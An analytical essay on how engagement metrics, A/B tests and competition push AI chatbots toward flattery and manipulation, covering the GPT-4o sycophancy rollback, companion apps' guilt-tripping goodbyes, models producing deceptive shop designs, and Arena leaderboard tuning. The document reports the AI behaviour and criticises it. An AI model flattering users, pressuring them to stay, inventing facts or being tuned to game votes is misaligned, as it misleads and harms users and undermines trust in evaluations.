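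The study did not measure users' trust, and it can't show that product metrics caused the decline. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou suggest that models may favour fluency and engagement over warnings, but note that the companies' design changes are not public. They found that models that read medical images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), so part of the decline may reflect better models. They also tested the models through the developer interface, which may behave differently from the consumer apps. Their results therefore concern changes to the models more than experiments with an app's prompts or screens.

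OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-5.3 Instant*, says that users found the previous model overly cautious or preachy, so the new one refuses less and gives fewer disclaimers. This claim is not specific to medicine. The announcement says the update "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and conversational flow, but doesn't say whether that feedback came from ratings, complaints or a controlled test.

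Removing some caveats may do no harm. A warning attached to every answer, right or wrong, doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. A warning attached mainly to shaky answers would help, but it interrupts the conversation just as much. If users give lower ratings to answers with either kind of warning, selecting for higher ratings will remove both.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

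People often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the app a last chance to keep them. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond to these goodbyes. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. The rates ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used emotional pressure.

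The researchers then measured the effect on people. In one experiment, 1,161 participants chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 | 0.23 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 |
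| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
| Complaint about not getting an answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| Protest that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 |
| Plea that the companion needs the user | 42 | 0.93 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the friendly farewell, but enjoyment didn't explain the difference. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger led people to send more messages after all five. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, including one who offered to talk again after eight that evening when the chatbot pretended to hold them back.

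A team that chose replies by counting minutes or messages would therefore pick the manipulative ones, even though people did not enjoy them. A longer test might lead the team to reject them, because in a further experiment the same tactics made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app, especially when the language was coercive or needy. The participants were paid and had used the companion for only 15 minutes, so these results may not carry over to people who have used one for months. The main experiment also measured use, not whether people believed what the companion told them.

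It isn't known whether the apps' owners arrived at these replies by testing. De Freitas and colleagues infer a commercial motive because the apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertisements. Flourish, which is run by a public benefit corporation, gave no such replies, which fits that reading. Chai fits it less well, because its own researchers have described choosing replies that lengthen conversations, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five that gave them. On three of the apps, the researchers chatted with popular characters shown on the screen, so the replies may reflect users' preference for clingy characters rather than any A/B test. The models may also have learned dramatic farewells from fiction.

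*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined long exchanges between chatbots and people who had developed delusions. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, and people already attached to a chatbot may both talk longer and prompt more romantic replies. But if a chatbot's claims to have feelings or be sentient do lengthen conversations, a team that chooses personas by conversation length will favour ones that mislead users about what they are talking to.

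### Closing offers and follow-up questions

General-purpose assistants have used milder versions of the same hint. In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Release Notes* (2026) that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI didn't explain in the notes how the phrasing arose or how it affected use. If the phrasing kept people chatting, as the hint did in the companion experiment, OpenAI gave up some engagement by reducing it, which would show that a company can override an engagement metric. A Center for Democracy & Technology study of manipulative chatbot design also includes ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*, so the concern extends beyond companion apps.

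*Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that asks customers follow-up questions to get more context before it recommends anything. In an A/B test, real shoppers had longer conversations with this version than with the existing one. The developers measured success by engagement, specifically the average number of exchanges per session. They did not expect the change to affect sales directly, since so many other things influence a purchase.

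Good questions can lead to better recommendations, as the developers intended, but the length of a conversation doesn't show whether they did. A shopper who answers four questions and gets the right coat has the same number of exchanges as one who answers four and gives up. The reported results also don't show whether shoppers trusted the recommendations more.

Optimising for other measures can have the opposite effect on the same feature. When Meta trained on heart reactions, the share of answers that ended in a follow-up question fell by roughly half.

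### Citations and visible reasoning

An assistant can show its sources or explain how it reached an answer so that users can check it, but many don't. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite evidence that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence, so its mere presence can increase both trust and over-reliance. Consistent with this, Steyvers and colleagues later found that longer explanations made people more confident in answers that were no more accurate.

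The same features can help if people engage with their content. In the fact-checking experiment from *Human-AI Complementarity*, people did better when they saw the evidence the assistant had found but not its verdict. A list of links looks much the same whether or not the linked pages support the answer, so its effect depends on how many users open the links. If users like links that they never open, a satisfaction test will favour links even when the pages don't support the answer.

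The claim that this selection takes place is an inference. Companies have reasons unrelated to engagement for showing sources and reasoning. For instance, when OpenAI let GPT-5.4 Thinking display a plan before its answer, it said in the release notes that the purpose was to let users change the model's course while it was working. The notes included no figures for the effect on use or trust.

### Designs that make people think first

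Some interfaces reduce over-reliance by making people work harder. Doctors use checklists and compulsory pauses in this way, and psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, people had to click to see the advice, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The simpler designs showed the advice and an explanation at once, sometimes with the AI's confidence.

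| Measure | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Would use the system often (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Found the system complex (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

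When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but people did much better on those questions with no AI. Across all questions, the forcing designs brought no significant gain. Judging by the averages, people with these designs were somewhat less likely to find the right ingredient when the AI was correct, which would have cancelled out most of the benefit.

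The study provides mixed evidence for its well-known finding that people liked the most effective designs least. The forcing designs scored lower for both preference and trust, but only the difference in complexity was statistically significant. The stronger evidence is that people tended to do better on the questions the AI got wrong when they trusted the system less and were less keen to use it, though this correlation doesn't prove that the forcing designs caused the dislike.

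The averages also obscure a difference between participants. Those who enjoy mental effort gained the most accuracy from the forcing designs but liked and trusted them less. Their preference score fell from 3.75 to 3.44 and their trust from 3.89 to 3.56, both significant drops. Among the other participants, trust stayed at 3.93 and preference rose slightly.

A company's satisfaction test would probably reject the forcing designs anyway, because it would have far more participants. Suppose the true difference in preference is the 0.16 points seen in the experiment, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point. With 2,000 users per version, the difference would be about five times its standard error, and the simpler design would clearly win. Checking overall accuracy probably wouldn't change the decision, because 56% and 57% are nearly the same. The company would have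 to examine the wrong answers separately to see what it would lose by rejecting the forcing designs.

The 30-second wait would probably fail an engagement test too. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare AI models. Visitors asked a second question in about 23% of the conversations. When the first answers took 2.7 times as long as expected for their length, that share fell by an estimated 2 percentage points, though within the margin of error the drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 4 points. A 30-second pause before a 5-second answer would make it seven times as slow. If the estimate held for a slowdown that large, the share would fall by about 4 points, a loss of one in six of the conversations that would have continued. The effect on visits over the following week was too small to distinguish from zero, so a company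 that tested retention might keep the pause.

There is less evidence from current chatbots. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* extends the idea to writing with AI. It summarises the earlier work as showing that stricter designs improved decisions but reduced usability, which is a stronger claim than the original averages support. Naveed and Fain's comparison of system prompts suggests a similar trade-off, since people were less satisfied with the assistant told to put accuracy first. But that prompt changed what the assistant said, while a forcing design changes only when and how people see the answer.

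### How a winning design spreads

A design that does well in one company's tests can spread to companies that never tested it, because designers copy successful sites and some firms sell the designs ready-made. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), which examined 11,000 shopping websites, found suppliers that openly advertised deceptive designs, including one that sold an add-on displaying invented orders to make products look popular. These suppliers knew what they were selling, so some deceptive designs are deliberate rather than accidental results of testing.

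Language models can also introduce deceptive designs, because they learn from existing websites. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build pages for an imaginary shoe shop with ChatGPT. The participants made neutral requests, such as asking for more newsletter sign-ups. All 20 pages contained deceptive designs, such as countdown timers and fake customer reviews, with an average of five per page. ChatGPT gave no warnings about the designs, and only four participants raised concerns.

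The business goal in those requests might have encouraged the tricks. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four models produce 1,080 parts of shopping sites, such as a basket or a form for cancelling a membership, under three sets of instructions. With no goal stated, 52.5% of the parts contained a deceptive design. Instructions to follow good practice for users reduced this only to 46.7%, which was not a significant improvement. Instructions to maximise sales, time on site, returning visitors and similar measures raised it to 68.3%.

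The researchers set a strict standard, counting a bright button if its colour was meant to create urgency and a sign-up form if it had no privacy policy. But some designs were plainly obstructive, such as a cancellation page that only let members pause their membership.

Imitation explains only part of this, because the mix of deceptive designs from the models was very different from that on real sites. Social pressure, such as urgent messages and claims about what other customers are doing, made up 91% of the deceptive designs in the 2019 survey of shopping sites but only 14% of those from the models, which relied much more on colour, prominence and missing information. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different methods to identify deception. Chen and colleagues also suggest that models may favour eye-catching designs because they are easy to code.

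These results matter for product testing because teams can ask a model to draft the versions they test. If the request mentions returning visitors, more of the drafts the test chooses from may be manipulative. The experiments covered shop pages, so whether the same happens when models write system prompts or personas for chatbots has yet to be tested.

### What companies do not publish

Companies release very little data on their experiments with prompts and interfaces. OpenAI's notes list many changes to ChatGPT, often several in a week, but the entries on caveats and teasers omit which versions it tested, on how many people and by what measure. The shopping-assistant paper gives more detail, but reports only conversation length. Anderson and colleagues may well be right that nearly all optimisation of these products, including interface A/B tests, centres on measures like engagement, but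 they offer no data to support this.

Outsiders can study the features a company releases, as the research on disclaimers and farewells did, but they rarely see the versions that lost. Without those versions, they can't measure selection, which depends on how a trait and survival vary together across all the candidates. For example, someone who finds a teaser at the end of an answer can't tell whether it beat nine plainer endings on reply rate or was the only ending written.

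## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. This is the best-documented case of a company launching a model because it did well on proxies. OpenAI published a post-mortem on 2 May. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, added details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The update had passed several checks, any of which could have stopped it.

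### Many candidates and a new reward

Engineers first built many versions of GPT-4o, each with a slightly different recipe for improving science, coding and vaguer traits such as intuition. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Neither account gives the number of candidates or how much they differed in flattery.

Training had already pushed the model towards approval. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considers useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But the company believes that this reward and other changes, such as those involving memory and fresher data, together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It did not say what the primary signal measured.

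Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but such tests can miss a problem that appears only when changes are combined. Suppose an honest correction earns 1 point more reward than flattery, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 0.4. Correction still leads by 0.6 after any one change, but all three together put flattery ahead by 0.2, and training starts to favour it.

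OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the cause is still not settled. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, but described thumbs ratings as a normal part of training. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) took the later post-mortem to mean that OpenAI had never used the ratings this way before, which surprised him because it had collected them for years. It is therefore unclear exactly what was new. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, but the post-mortem does not list that message among the causes.

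### What the offline and safety tests could detect

Offline evaluations test a candidate model on prepared prompts before any user sees it. OpenAI's covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of the evaluations in the launch process tracked sycophancy, although the company's written rules for its models prohibited it. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance and how models mirror their users, but their work was not yet part of that process.

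Testing for sycophancy was feasible. Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on its own. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, concluded in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company had not run the right tests and so did not know its model was breaking its rules. Naveed and Fain found that ordinary knowledge tests can miss sycophancy, so good scores on them offered little reassurance.

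OpenAI's launch-blocking safety checks dealt mostly with malicious users, and the company also tested answers to high-stakes questions about suicide and health. It used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases. Checks for malicious users work best when the request itself is a warning sign, as when someone asks for help with a cyberattack. They are less suited to a person who describes a business plan or mentions giving up a medicine, because that person means no harm and the danger comes from the model's approval. While the update was live, users reported that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication, according to Georgetown Law.

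### What the A/B test counted

OpenAI then tried the remaining candidates on some of its users. A version that employees called HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote that the small number of people who tried the model seemed to like it, but did not mention any increase in how many came back daily. Neither account gives the number of participants, the length of the test or the size of the increase.

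The test could show that people liked HH, but not whether they liked it for being more useful or more flattering. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to distinguish the two. HH's win was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in this kind of test. A model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them whether or not its answers have improved.

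OpenAI had released an earlier GPT-4o update, in August 2024, without fully knowing why users preferred it. In its notes on that update, the company wrote that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version, but that it was still researching how to measure and describe such differences in behaviour.

An average over all users can also hide harm to a few. Before the launch, OpenAI's researchers had warned of this in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study of emotional conversations with the chatbot. They expected any effects to fall on a small population, and said that averages or samples from the whole platform might not reveal them.

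Test users had liked HH, but ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". The complaints may have come from a minority while most people went on preferring HH. Or people may have enjoyed the praise until absurd questions and shared screenshots made it obvious that everyone got it, which someone in a private test might never discover. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which is closer to the second explanation. The company has published no figures that would settle the question.

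### The testers' objection

The last stage of testing was a hands-on review that OpenAI calls a "vibe check", meant to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. It partly worked, because members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. A few experts can notice such a tone quickly, but they can't measure how often a model flatters people across millions of conversations, or whether anyone believes something false as a result.

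The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements can be true if the discussion never entered the formal review. Each account has a weakness, since OpenAI was defending its reputation and some of the newspaper's sources were anonymous. OpenAI has not said who approved the launch or what scores a model needed to pass.

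OpenAI weighed good evaluations and A/B results against the "subjective flags" of its testers, and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later described the decision as "the wrong call", and Willison considered it the biggest mistake in the episode.

Experiments often prove designers wrong, which was a reasonable argument for launching, but the testers had noticed something the A/B test could not detect. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be better or merely more flattering, and would win the A/B test either way. If testers complain about flattery 60% of the time when the model is merely flattering and 20% of the time when it is better, a complaint raises the probability that it is merely flattering from 50% to 75%. Adding more users to the A/B test would not change that figure, because both kinds of model would still win.

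### Why the rollback was a partial remedy

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. In the release notes, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. By Sunday, the company had decided to withdraw it. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

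The new prompt did not change the model's training. Sanmi Koyejo, a researcher at Stanford, told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

Restoring the old version did not solve the problem either. Employees called that version GG, and it had come out in late March (it is probably the GPT-4o update that the release notes list for 27 March). OpenAI described its behaviour as "more balanced", which may well have been true compared with HH. But according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had posted that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic. Those updates included GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing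 its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The rollback therefore undid one round of selection and kept any flattery that earlier rounds had added. User preferences had shaped those rounds too. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices in millions of side-by-side comparisons. There were also signs of trouble before HH, in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

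GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI did not introduce a less sycophantic default until August, when it launched GPT-5. OpenAI says GPT-5 was also better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. GPT-4o soon returned for paying users and stayed in ChatGPT until OpenAI retired it in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

### Heavy use and well-being

OpenAI already had some evidence that frequent use was not always a good sign. With the MIT Media Lab, it had run a four-week trial in which 981 adults agreed to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

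People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier and socialised less with other people. They were also more emotionally dependent on it and showed more problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences. These links remained after the researchers adjusted for each person's state at the start. In a more exploratory analysis, people who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it.

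A retention measure would count many of these heavy users as successes. But the trial does not show that heavy use caused their problems, because Fang and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot and the topic but let people choose how long to talk. Someone who was having a bad month may have turned to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not rule out that outside influences, such as holidays and the season, affected the changes they saw over the month.

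The randomised comparison between voice and text is more reassuring. People assigned the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, about 40% longer than the 4.35 minutes of those assigned text. Yet *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a summary that MIT Media Lab wrote with OpenAI, reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes over the study. A design can therefore increase use without visibly harming the average user.

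That finding may not apply to the people clinicians worry about most. The heaviest user in the trial averaged less than 28 minutes a day, while some of the people in the Times investigation talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The trial also took place before HH was released, so it can't measure that version's effects.

### How much harm the update caused

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

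Such cases are strong evidence that ChatGPT sometimes reinforced delusions, but they don't show how many crises the April update caused. HH was available for about five days, while the reporters describe harmful conversations throughout the spring and summer. One California teenager who died by suicide in April had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before HH came out. The reporters were also looking for crises, so their total can't be used to calculate a rate or compared with the number that would have occurred anyway.

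The Human Line Project, a victim-support group, has gathered a larger collection of about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, and The Decoder reports that most involve GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so it would probably appear in many of the cases even if other models were equally risky.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding the two figures would count some people twice.

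These are signs that software detected in messages, not diagnoses. OpenAI warns that detecting rare events means accepting some false alarms. If the software wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, most of the reported 0.07%. It could also miss people who were ill but showed few signs in their messages. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range includes people who might be vulnerable, whether or not a chatbot has harmed them.

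Even if the estimates were accurate, they would not measure the harm from the update. People develop psychosis and mania without chatbots, and the figures don't separate users whom ChatGPT made worse from users who were already ill when they wrote to it. The figures also cover traffic in the autumn, after GPT-5 had become the default, so they don't measure what happened in April.

The most direct way to estimate the harm would be to compare people who received HH with similar people who kept the older version. OpenAI's A/B test created two such groups, but the company was not then searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Even with a good detector, the test might have been too small. If each version had 100,000 users and 0.07% of users normally showed signs of psychosis or mania, that would be about 70 people in each group. HH would have had to raise that number by about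 a third for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. An increase of a tenth would probably have gone unnoticed, yet across the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, it would have meant 35,000 more people showing these signs.

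## How competition between companies rewards the same measures

A company can change its own training and launch tests, but it can't stop a rival from offering a more agreeable assistant. Users who prefer the rival's answers can switch within minutes, and the company then loses the revenue they bring in. Competition therefore selects among products much as an A/B test selects among versions, except that no single company can ignore the result.

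### A two-company game

Suppose two companies share 100 users, and each user is worth one point of profit. Each company offers either a plain assistant or a pleasing one, which people enjoy more but trust too much. Forty users at each company never switch. The other 20 all choose the pleasing assistant if only one company offers it, and split evenly if the assistants are alike. A pleasing assistant costs its maker 4 points in complaints and lawsuits.

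| Company's assistant | Rival's assistant | Profit if no switcher notices the misplaced trust | Profit if half of them notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 50 | 50 |
| Pleasing | Plain | 56 | 46 |
| Plain | Pleasing | 40 | 50 |
| Pleasing | Pleasing | 46 | 46 |

If nobody notices the flattery, a company earns more by offering the pleasing assistant, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore offer it and earn 46 each, although they would have earned 50 each if both had offered a plain one. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company that gives up flattery alone drops from 46 to 40, and its rival flatters the users it loses anyway.

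The last column assumes that switchers who notice the problem choose the plain assistant. In this example, offering the plain assistant becomes the better choice for both companies once more than 30% of switchers notice. If flattery cost the companies nothing, more than half would have to notice.

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove more generally that a user who works out how much each AI would really benefit her, and then picks the best, can do nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned one. The proof requires that some weighted combination of the AIs' goals comes close to her own. For example, a doctor might choose among medical AIs that each favour a different sponsor's drugs, so that their biases cancel out. But no weighting can cancel a bias that all the companies share, and they may all profit from users who trust too much.

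*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) shows that competition can also reward firms that sell predictions for being less accurate, even when users judge accuracy perfectly. A firm without rivals wins the most users by being right most often, but that may not be its best strategy once it has rivals. Suppose a rival is already right about 60 users out of 100. A firm that is right about the same 60 will get half of them, or 30, while one that is right only about the other 40 will get all 40. The firm earns more by being less accurate, but users gain too, because everyone can now get a right answer from one of the two firms. The harm therefore comes from competing for users who can't tell which product serves them better, not from competition itself.

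### Simulated markets for sales, votes and attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training a model to win over an audience makes it less honest. They set up three simulated markets, in which a model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, or social media posts from news articles. They instructed it to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who read two messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one of the messages.

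El and Zou trained two open 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes competing messages from the same source and trains on the one that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought, so that it can learn which parts of a message appealed to people. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for several kinds of problem. The table gives results for text feedback, which won slightly more often on average.

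| Market and model | Wins against the untrained model | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresents the product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Adds figures not in the source | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Adds figures not in the source | 5.1% | 6.4% |
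| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Adds figures not in the source | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Adds figures not in the source | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Both models also became more likely to use populist language in speeches and to encourage unsafe acts in posts. One trained model wrote that a watch case was silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

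The paper's abstract makes the effects sound larger than they were. The 188.6% rise in disinformation it reports is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. It also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

Llama's pitches won about 6 percentage points more often than an even split, but the share that misrepresented the product rose by only 0.3 points, so deception can't explain most of the extra sales either. Most must have come from pitches that were simply more persuasive. Deception seems to have been a by-product, as one would expect if selection favoured a vivid, specific style that sometimes leads to invented details.

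El and Zou tested the product pitches on people, but not the speeches or posts. The 38 participants compared pairs of pitches for 49 products and preferred the trained Llama model's version in 56.2% of their choices, very close to the simulated figure. When El and Zou replaced the characters with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and where they lived, the models still won more often and produced more populism and misrepresentation. But on average, the invented election figures no longer increased, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

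A simulated shopper never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the case isn't silicone. The experiment therefore resembles the column of the game in which nobody notices. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may recognise fabrications and punish them. The training also involved no rival company that adapted in response, so the experiment shows only one part of a race between companies, which is how an audience's choices can change a model.

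### Leaderboards based on votes

Companies also compete for places on public leaderboards. On the best known, Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick took second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that Meta had entered an "experimental chat version", which Arena said Meta had customised "to optimize for human preference". This version wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell to fifth place when Arena adjusted for length and formatting, and the standard public version later ranked 32nd. The 30-place gap overstates the difference in quality, because many models had almost the same score.

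Arena's own analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Adjusting the rankings for tone and style lowered the tuned Llama model and raised Claude 3.7, which had a plainer style. Length mattered far more than tone, and emojis made almost no difference. The data can't show that cheerfulness caused the wins, since the more cheerful models may also have given better answers.

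Arena votes also reflect ability. Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, used them to estimate how much users gained from new models between July 2024 and July 2025. Better capabilities accounted for 61% of the average user's gain and 71% of the gain in coding. For practical guidance, tone, readability and formatting accounted for about 45%, so style mattered more for the kind of advice that users find harder to check. Voters also strongly disliked tentative answers. This preference could make users' trust less well calibrated, because Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged a model's accuracy better when its wording reflected its uncertainty.

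Companies can try many versions before they choose one to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before it launched Llama 4. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. To show how much luck can add, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

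LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error for those two scores overlap. It estimates that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. That is a good answer to the charge that luck inflates scores, but new votes remove only the effect of luck. If a company picks the variant whose flattery voters like best, new voters will like it too, and the higher score will last. LMArena says that private testing helps companies find their best models, which is true only if the model with the most votes is the best one.

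Arena has since tightened its rules, but companies may still test several variants in private (Arena, 2026). Under the same policy, a model's score stays preliminary until it has collected enough votes after release. A company that launches a model early on Arena must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model to the public. This requirement prevents a repeat of Meta's substitution, but a company can comply by releasing the version it tuned for votes to everyone.

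Many of the leaderboard places that companies compete for may also mean very little. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined another leaderboard, which ranks models by test scores instead of votes. Of 394 gaps between neighbouring models, 391 were too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before allowing for private testing.

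### Commercial pressure at OpenAI

OpenAI's experience after the sycophantic update of April 2025 shows how users and rivals can push a company back towards a warmer assistant. In August, it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less. Some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that, within days, Sam Altman said paying users could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would track its usage to help decide when to retire it.

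In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four of them told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users gained a choice of personalities, and OpenAI described its next model, GPT-5.1, as "warmer by default and more conversational", as Caoui notes.

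This is close to the game's prediction that a company loses out if it cuts flattery and its rivals don't. But OpenAI's rivals were also improving, so the pressure may have had little to do with GPT-5's manner. In December, Altman raised the alert to "code red". By then Google's Gemini 3 had beaten ChatGPT on several tests. Search Engine Journal reports that the memo called for faster and more reliable answers, a wider range of topics and more personalisation. Most of those changes would help users even if they didn't make ChatGPT more likeable.

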